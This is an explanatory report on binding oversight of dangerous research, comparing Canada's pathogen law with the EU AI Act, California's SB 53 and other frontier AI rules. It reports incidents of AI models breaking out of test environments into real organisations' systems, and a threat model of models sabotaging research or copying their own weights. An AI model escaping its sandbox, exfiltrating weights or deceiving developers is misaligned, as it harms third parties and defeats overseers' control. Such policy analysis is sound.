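# Binding oversight of dangerous research and whether it could be applied to frontier AI

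## What makes oversight of research binding?

Governments oversee dangerous research through rules that set who may do the work, under what conditions, and when it must stop. These rules apply to laboratories that handle deadly pathogens and to people who work with nuclear material. Companies that build the most capable AI systems face far fewer such rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, described AI risk management as still "largely voluntary" at the start of 2026. A few governments, though, had begun to turn some of the companies' practices into legal duties.

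METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares AI developers to pathogen researchers and nuclear developers in its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Pathogen researchers and nuclear developers have to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys what they make, and METR thinks the same should hold for developers of AI that could automate AI research or help build biological weapons. Whether the comparison holds up depends a good deal on what the pathogen and nuclear rules require and what makes them binding.

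### Frontier AI before its release

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing software or answering questions in chemistry. Because newer models keep overtaking older ones, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. This is a sensible description but awkward to use in law, because a company can calculate training compute in advance but can't be sure what a model can do until someone has built and tested it.

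Building a frontier AI model starts with a training run. The developer feeds large amounts of text, images and other data to a network of simple processing units, and adjusts the strength of the connections between them when the network makes mistakes. These strengths are the model's "weights", and anyone with a copy of them has the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, developers adapt the model for particular uses, typically alternating between more training and more testing until they are satisfied with the results.

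Then people start using the model, and the first users usually work for the developer. This internal use may happen before release or without it. Apollo Research (2025), an organisation that studies AI risks, calls it "internal deployment". When its researchers Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) examined the subject in April 2025, governance of internal use for highly advanced systems appeared to be absent, though laws passed since then touch on it. If the company releases the model, it may let customers use it over the internet while keeping the weights to itself, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it can't withdraw them.

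METR gives three ways that a model available only inside a company might still harm people outside it. Thieves may steal the weights. Employees may secretly misuse a powerful model. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging further research or copying its own weights to outside machines. METR adds that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but thieves can still steal a trained model's weights even if nobody is running it.

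The events of summer 2026 don't quite fit any of the three. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described one of the models as "an internal-only prototype" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. One of the three models involved was an internal research model, so a rule that applies only from the day of release would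 not have covered it or OpenAI's prototype.

### Promises, and three ways to make them stick

Most large AI developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which precautions. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar contents in each: thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, security for the model's weights, limits on how people can use the model, and conditions under which the company would halt its deployment plans.

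Oversight of research is binding when an outside authority can enforce its rules with penalties or by stopping the work. A pathogen law and an AI developer's voluntary framework contain rather similar provisions, but the developer can rewrite its framework or conclude that the condition for halting hasn't been met yet. As long as the framework is only a promise, no outsider can fine the company or order it to stop. A binding statute can still require much less than a voluntary framework.

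Oversight of research is usually binding for one of three reasons, and the most familiar is a statute with penalties. Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) forbids anyone to knowingly work with the microbes and toxins it covers without a licence. The Act applies no matter who funds the research, and people who break it can go to prison.

A funding condition binds only those who accept a funder's money, and the funder enforces it by withdrawing that money. The United States Government (2026) set such conditions in its July policy on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties; the disputed ones make a pathogen more dangerous. Grant recipients who violate the policy can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set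 up equivalent oversight, and are warned that refusing may count against them if they apply for funding later. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require legislation. This is a serious limit for AI, because frontier developers are funded mainly by investment and sales and could do without research grants.

The third source is a treaty that states carry into national law. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office, reports that the Convention opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and commits its members never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty addresses states rather than individual scientists, but Article IV fills that gap on paper. The article, reproduced in UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, obliges each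 member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads this as a duty to enact criminal law.

More than twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, Pearson and Sims (1998), in *National Implementation Measures*, found that only some members had passed legislation to implement it. They pointed to the 1995 Tokyo attack by the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo as a reminder that criminal law matters because a private group can do what the treaty forbids governments to do. A treaty therefore binds a laboratory only as far as national law enforces it. Under nuclear treaties, there is also an outside check, because the International Atomic Energy Agency uses measures called safeguards to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

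### One laboratory and seven working parts

A complete regime has seven parts. A trigger is the fact that brings work under the rules, and prior approval is permission required before the work begins. Safety standards govern how the work is done, inspection checks whether it meets them, and incident reporting informs the authority when something has gone wrong. The last two parts are a power to stop the work and penalties for breaking the rules. Canada's Act contains all seven, so it is a convenient example of how they operate.

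Suppose a university laboratory in Canada wants to grow a bacterium that the government's public registry lists in Risk Group 3. Microbes in this group are likely to cause serious disease in a person, but they are unlikely to spread, and treatment usually exists.

The Act applies from the day a laboratory receives the bacterium, whatever the scientists plan to do with it, because possessing or storing it is a controlled activity. The Act also covers microbes that aren't in the registry if they fit the description of a risk group. Some toxins are covered only above a minimum quantity. An ordinary laboratory can't get a licence for the smallpox virus, the only pathogen on a schedule of prohibited agents.

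The Minister of Health may issue our laboratory a licence only after concluding that the work poses "no undue risk" to the public. Before that, the university must name a biological safety officer with the qualifications the regulations require. The licence specifies the facility, the microbes or risk groups, and how long it lasts. For certain microbes in Risk Groups 3 and 4, nobody may enter the relevant part of the building without a personal security clearance or an escort who has one.

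The standards come from several sources. The Act requires "all reasonable precautions", the minister can attach conditions to the licence, and regulations can cover details such as ventilation and computer security. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Notification and Reporting under the HPTA and HPTR* (2017) explains to licence holders that the Canadian Biosafety Standard adds requirements for day-to-day practice. Laboratories in many countries organise such precautions into four biosafety levels, according to how dangerous the work is.

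Inspectors may enter at any reasonable time. They can open containers, take samples, copy documents and search the laboratory's computers, and they need a warrant only to enter a private home whose occupant refuses them. If they find a breach, or think one is likely, they can order the laboratory to fix it at its own expense. These inspectors only visit, while some other regimes use embedded examiners, who are outside inspectors working permanently at the company or plant they oversee.

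If the bacterium escapes, makes somebody ill or goes missing, the university must tell the minister "without delay". The Act generally bars prosecutors from using such a report against the person who made it, unless the report was knowingly false or the person showed reckless disregard for others. This is presumably because people who fear prosecution keep quiet. Even so, the Government of Canada presented its 2026 amendments partly as a way to prevent underreporting by lowering the reporting threshold.

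The minister can suspend a laboratory's licence through an ordinary procedure or an emergency one. In the ordinary procedure, the minister must first hear the laboratory's side, and the decision takes effect 31 days after the written notice arrives. The laboratory can ask for a review by three experts, one of whom it chooses, and the request puts the decision on hold during the review. If the minister sees "serious and imminent danger", the minister can suspend the licence immediately by telling the holder, without hearing from the laboratory first. The laboratory can still ask for the review, but the licence stays suspended during it. Once either kind of suspension takes effect, the laboratory has five days to destroy the bacterium or transfer it to a facility that has permission to hold it, subject to any measures the minister specifies.

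Penalties depend on the danger and the offender's state of mind. Breaking the rules on a Risk Group 3 microbe can bring a fine of up to a million Canadian dollars, five years in prison, or both. Recklessly failing to take precautions, and so putting the public at risk, carries up to ten years, and a deliberate release that is likely to kill carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. Directors who authorised an offence are personally guilty of it. For most laboratories, though, losing the licence is probably a stronger threat than a fine, because a fined laboratory can keep working.

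American rules on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered laboratories may hold, have nearly the same structure. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) includes sections on registration, restricted experiments, inspections, reports of theft, loss or release, and civil money penalties.

### What the rules are meant to catch

Canada's Act does not apply to drugs that the country's food and drug law allows to be sold, even if they contain a pathogen. A weakened virus can therefore require a pathogen licence while scientists develop it into a vaccine, then fall under drug law once the vaccine is approved. Rules on research control who may hold or do something dangerous, whereas rules on products control what may reach a buyer, with most checks made just before sale.

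METR observes that crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys follow the product pattern because the main risk falls on the consumer. Testing AI models before release follows the same pattern, and METR accepts that this prevents many harms. The pattern would be reasonable for AI as a whole if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption. The disagreement is over how much danger arises before release. That question also bears on the research exemption, a clause that takes research, or testing before release, out of a law's scope. Such a clause does little harm when laboratory work endangers nobody outside the laboratory, but when the work does endanger outsiders, the clause removes the rules during the period when they are needed.

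Regimes also differ in whether they address accidents, malicious acts or both. Biosafety, as the United States Government defines it, reduces the risk of unintentional exposure or release, while biosecurity guards against theft, misuse and intentional release. The precautions overlap less than one might expect. Air filters help contain an accidental release but won't stop a dishonest employee, which is the purpose of background checks. Canada's Act covers both kinds of risk, and since 2026 its preamble has also mentioned the theft of sensitive information. That is closer to the AI case, where a thief would want to copy the numbers that make up a model. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, treats unreleased models as a prime target for theft, misuse and sabotage by hostile states and others, and judges the industry's security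 likely insufficient against them.

With AI, the two categories can also overlap. Anthropic attributed its three incidents mainly to operational failures, which a biologist would classify under safety. For the affected organisations, they were break-ins that involved stolen credentials and, in one case, access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. A regime that dealt only with theft from AI companies would not have covered them. It also could not have relied on the victims to report them, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything until the company told them.

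## What does the law require of AI developers before release?

At the start of December 2026, two statutes in force in the European Union and the United States put specific duties on frontier developers: the EU AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, and California's SB 53. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and the US federal government has two voluntary schemes. None of these requires a developer to get permission before training a model. Some of the duties begin before release, but lawyers disagree about how early and about which models they cover.

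### The incidents of summer 2026

The intrusions of summer 2026 make a good test case because they happened while companies were testing their models. Google was involved as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's disclosure on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also mentions that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, got into a data portal of Australia's public healthcare system.

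Some of the legal response has relied on laws written without AI in mind. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists two examples. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

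Unlike most AI rules, laws against hacking apply whether or not a model is on sale. But they deal with a break-in after it has happened, and liability often depends on what a person knew or intended. This makes them hard to apply when the developer believed its model was sealed off from the internet.

### Europe's duties for the largest models

The *EU AI Act* (2024) applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their training compute in advance, this deadline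 could arrive before a training run has finished.

Article 55 then imposes four duties on the developer:

- test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from the model's development
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

The Act does not set a deadline in days for the reports. It defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death, serious harm to property, or a breach of the EU's rules on fundamental rights. A break-in that exposes a few hundred rows of data might or might not meet that definition.

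Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes a measure in the code that applies during development as well as at release. Companies that sign the code may "only proceed" if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". This is a little like prior approval, except that the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

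The duties took effect in August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can demand documents and gain access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that does not comply.

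The AI Office used these powers quickly. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, took effect on 10 August. The office sent its first formal requests for information two weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

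Restriction, withdrawal and recall concern the market, so they do little about a model that only the developer's own staff use. To limit internal use or interrupt a training run, the Commission would probably have to rely on its power to request "mitigation measures", which it can use only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Another weakness, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares, is that a company can reply that it has shut the model down and moved on to another one.

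### The dispute over the research exemption

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets the law's scope, mainly determines whether any of this applied to the summer's tests. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but appears to have left these provisions unchanged.

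Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the incidents fall outside the Act. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny. He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one put into service.

Other parts of the law support Scannell. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and this exclusion seems to cover OpenAI's internal-only prototype. According to the preamble, the European Union wanted product-oriented research and testing to stay outside the rules until the product is on the market or in service.

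The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. Anthropic's testers thought they were running a closed exercise, so it is hard to say they were conducting a trial of that kind.

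On the other side, a Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison only partly supports the Commission's position, because Canada's pathogen law applies from the day a laboratory receives a microbe, whereas on the official's reading the AI Act would apply only once the model had escaped.

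Pistillo, a researcher at Apollo Research, argues that the Act could also apply to AI systems used only inside the company that developed them. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a developer that gives its staff a model to work with has arguably put a system into service, even without a customer. Systems that exist only for scientific research would still be exempt, as would testing before internal use begins.

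This reading is hard to apply to frontier developers for two reasons. First, the Act's definition of "putting into service" mentions only AI systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to models. Article 2(1), which lists whom the law covers, mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market. Second, the developer's own use must take place in the EU, and most leading developers are American. Pistillo suggests that a provision on systems whose output people use in the EU could cover foreign companies instead, but he calls the matter an open question.

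The Commission's third argument is based on Article 55. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This fits Article 55's reference to risks from development, and it makes sense for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, but it is less convincing for one that never leaves the company. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act was product legislation and that experts had yet to agree how the office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing.

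On the wording alone, Scannell seems to have the better case for a prototype that was never on sale. The Commission's case is much stronger if a model involved was already on the European market, because Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model reaches the market. A company can also run a dangerous test on a released model, and it would be odd to excuse that just because it is called "testing".

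According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a report that the Act required on the RubyGems test incident in May. OpenAI's duty to report predated the Commission's power to fine, which may complicate any attempt to punish what happened before August. Tech Policy Press quotes a European small-business association that found it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the Hugging Face breach came just days before the enforcement powers took effect.

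In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the office had already asked about security in its first round of requests to developers of advanced models, including whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of. The Commission's panel of independent scientific advisers also held a special meeting on 9 October about losses of control.

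*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That suggests the Commission may rely on Article 55 as well as on the escape. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

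### Laws in three American states

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), passed in 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This makes what used to be a voluntary promise enforceable, but companies still write their own frameworks, and a vague one gives the state little to enforce.

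Pistillo points out that California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, while the EU AI Act never mentions internal use by name. The Californian law also requires them to send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office therefore receives some information about models that the public may never see.

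The word "catastrophic" limits the law's scope. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* gives the threshold as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and nothing the companies have disclosed about the summer's intrusions comes close to that.

The rules on reporting have a similar gap. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under SB 53 as enacted, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in during a hacking exercise that injured nobody would probably not qualify. Of the two laws in force, the Californian one is therefore clearer about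 covering internal use, but the European one is more likely to cover these particular incidents.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before anyone writes stricter rules. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check what the companies report. This is reasonable if the government gets that evidence. The report concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

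New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the Act's definition.

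Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, which neither California nor New York does. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. If a company's framework covers training and internal use, an auditor would have reason to check what the company does at those stages instead of relying on the company's own account.

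*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, describes an emerging consensus in these laws that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks. The laws differ much more on penalties. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and $1 million for a single violation in California. A large developer could treat the California fine as a minor expense, although it might still worry about the publicity.

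### Federal schemes without penalties

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, applies before release, but developers' cooperation is voluntary. According to the Federation of American Scientists, federal agencies write classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to a first group of "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

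This access comes after the developer has trained the model and possibly used it internally for months. The order deals with cyber capabilities, so its classified tests won't necessarily identify a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The federation itself objects that developers can't see the tests or check that the agency applies them consistently, so they may decide that taking part isn't worth the trouble. It proposes having independent, federally funded research centres run the assessments.

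The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

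The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards are ready. Auditors could still look at how a company tests and uses its unreleased models, which might make the Accord more relevant to the summer's incidents than the executive order is. But the Accord's commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks one faces embarrassment or political pressure instead of a fine.

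### No permission needed to train

The closest thing to prior approval of a training run is the EU AI Act's requirement that developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk. The developer can continue without waiting for an answer. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects that argument, the developer must carry out the duties for models with systemic risk, but the rejection does not prohibit training. Californian law does not require approval either, and the federal schemes impose no legal duties. Pending American bills would create stronger powers, including the power to shut down dangerous systems.

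Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a company must get a national authority to approve its plan before testing certain high-risk systems in the real world, such as software that screens job applicants. In most cases, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The authority can carry out unannounced inspections, and if a serious incident occurs, the company must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test. The Act contains no equivalent for training a frontier model or for testing one inside the company that built it.

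## Why has AI governance fallen behind AI capability?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States were working on AI well before the intrusions of summer 2026. The table shows when the main laws began, passed and became enforceable against frontier developers.

| Law | Early step | Adopted or signed | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2026 |
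| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature's vote, June 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |

California was the quickest. SB 53 entered the state senate on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September, according to Plural Policy's bill tracker, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The European Union started much earlier but was planning for other kinds of AI. According to CSIS, the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to make its draft cover generative models, which produce text and images.

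### Five doublings in eighteen months

The growth of METR's "time horizon" gives a rough measure of how fast AI is improving. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

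The RAISE Act will have taken about 18 months to go from the legislature's vote to taking effect. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon doubles five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. If the best model could complete one-hour tasks on the day of the vote, the best model on the day the law took effect could complete 32-hour tasks. SB 53 took just under 12 months from introduction to taking effect, enough time for the horizon to grow about tenfold.

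The same 18-month delay would have mattered less a few years ago. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that proposed the metric, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. At the seven-month pace, the horizon would grow only sixfold in 18 months. So the gap seems to have widened because the technology sped up, with little sign that legislatures slowed down.

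The doubling time looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would mean that time horizons grow by a factor of between 23 and 47 over 18 months. The horizons are much less certain than the trend, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

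However, the same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same gain in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes were barely easier for AI than tasks taking them half an hour. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This mostly affects comparisons with older models, since difficulty rises more steadily once tasks are longer than half an hour.

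The measure also leaves out most work that a computer can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful, though the newest models came close to an acceptable standard. Models from a year earlier had been clearly below it. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI also found the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that it may not extend to other kinds of work.

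In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. For 1 September 2026, the projection gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes). The exact ratio is doubtful because the projection relies on a separate index of AI ability and Naam had little data from Anthropic. Still, a gap that large suggests that the factor of 32 overstates how much more useful the models become in ordinary work while a law is on its way.

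A time horizon also doesn't measure danger. A model that can finish a week of programming isn't necessarily as good at helping somebody grow a pathogen. The measure is probably most informative about hacking, because hacking is software work with results that are easy to check. As models improve, a fixed compute threshold or a list of approved tests can go out of date before it takes effect, but a duty to report break-ins is as useful for a strong model as for a weak one.

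### Speed, private money and two older technologies

The easiest explanation for the lag is that AI moves too fast for government. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that companies release frontier models on a timescale of months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

But governments can move quickly when they want to. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. It acted after another company reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The episode was a poor example of oversight, and Sexton considers it a reason to replace improvised orders with a predictable process.

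Historical cases are also evidence against speed as the main cause. The United States passed its first nuclear law in 1946, a year after the first bombs, when the state owned the technology and employed the people who understood it. Rules on gain-of-function research took well over a decade, although virus experiments changed far more slowly than AI models do.

Private funding is a better but incomplete explanation. Frontier developers don't depend on research grants, so officials couldn't impose funding conditions on them as they did on gain-of-function research, and AI had no early rules for a legislature to build on. But private funding doesn't explain the absence of a statute, because a statute can cover private laboratories, as Canada's pathogen law does. And the US government controlled the grants for virus research the whole time and still took more than ten years.

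The two older cases also differ in how easily the government could recognise the danger and whose knowledge it depended on, which may matter more. After Hiroshima, few people needed persuading that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and the government had its own experts. With gain-of-function research, scientists disagreed about which experiments were too risky, and many of those best placed to judge were doing the work themselves. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that both factors are worth examining.

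### No agreed measure of danger

Governments disagree about which AI models are dangerous and what counts as a disaster. California sets high thresholds for casualties and damage, which is typical of the American state laws and bills that CSIS compared. But the EU's list of serious incidents also includes environmental harm and serious disruption of infrastructure.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's public estimates in May 2026 put only three models above California's compute threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between the EU's lower threshold and California's. Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws had alarmed the White House a month earlier, was not among the three. One likely reason is that outsiders struggle to estimate compute that a company doesn't disclose.

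Even so, lawmakers can act without a complete definition. Every American bill in the CSIS comparison covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. The disagreement is mostly about what else to cover. Lawmakers can also allow for later corrections, as the EU did by letting the Commission add models below its threshold. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 allowed the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed this power to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Some of the trouble with definitions therefore results from political bargaining and isn't an independent cause of delay.

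### Evidence that stays with the developers

Much of the best evidence about frontier AI is held by the companies that build it. METR had unusually good access to internal data when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent legislators from checking METR's reasoning.

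The American government has limited means to assess AI models itself. Its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton calls too small to assess models systematically. He wants at least $100 million a year. California's first frontier AI bill would have covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, so CAISI's whole budget is 15% of what a developer might spend on computing for one such model. Developers take part in CAISI's testing voluntarily and can withdraw.

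The companies do share a good deal, though. CSIS lists pre-release testing agreements between CAISI and five developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic despite the redactions, and Naam praises OpenAI for releasing detailed data on how its models perform in its own research. The explanation is also somewhat circular, because officials know less than the companies partly when they can't demand information. A law requiring disclosure would close part of that gap. Missing evidence is a good reason to delay detailed safety standards, but it is a weak excuse for not requesting the evidence.

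### Competition with China

President Trump's administration has treated regulation as a disadvantage in international competition over AI. CSIS describes a policy of removing obstacles to AI development so that the United States prevails, particularly against China. Some people who take AI's risks seriously share part of this concern about competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build advanced AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. If American rules slowed American developers but not their Chinese rivals, the most capable models might end up under weaker oversight.

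Rivalry doesn't always lead to less control. The 1946 nuclear law kept the technology in government hands even as relations with the Soviet Union were worsening, and the June 2026 directive cut off a leading American model during the supposed race. The argument also applies much better to some rules than to others. A country that halted training for a long time could well lose its lead, but it seems very unlikely that China would overtake the United States because of a rule requiring OpenAI to report a break-in within three days. Amodei himself thinks developers in democratic countries could slow down together without giving up America's lead.

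### How SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed

California came close to a much stronger law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have comprehensive safety protocols before training a model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would also have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to turn off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or for imminent threats to public safety. The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and put duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power.

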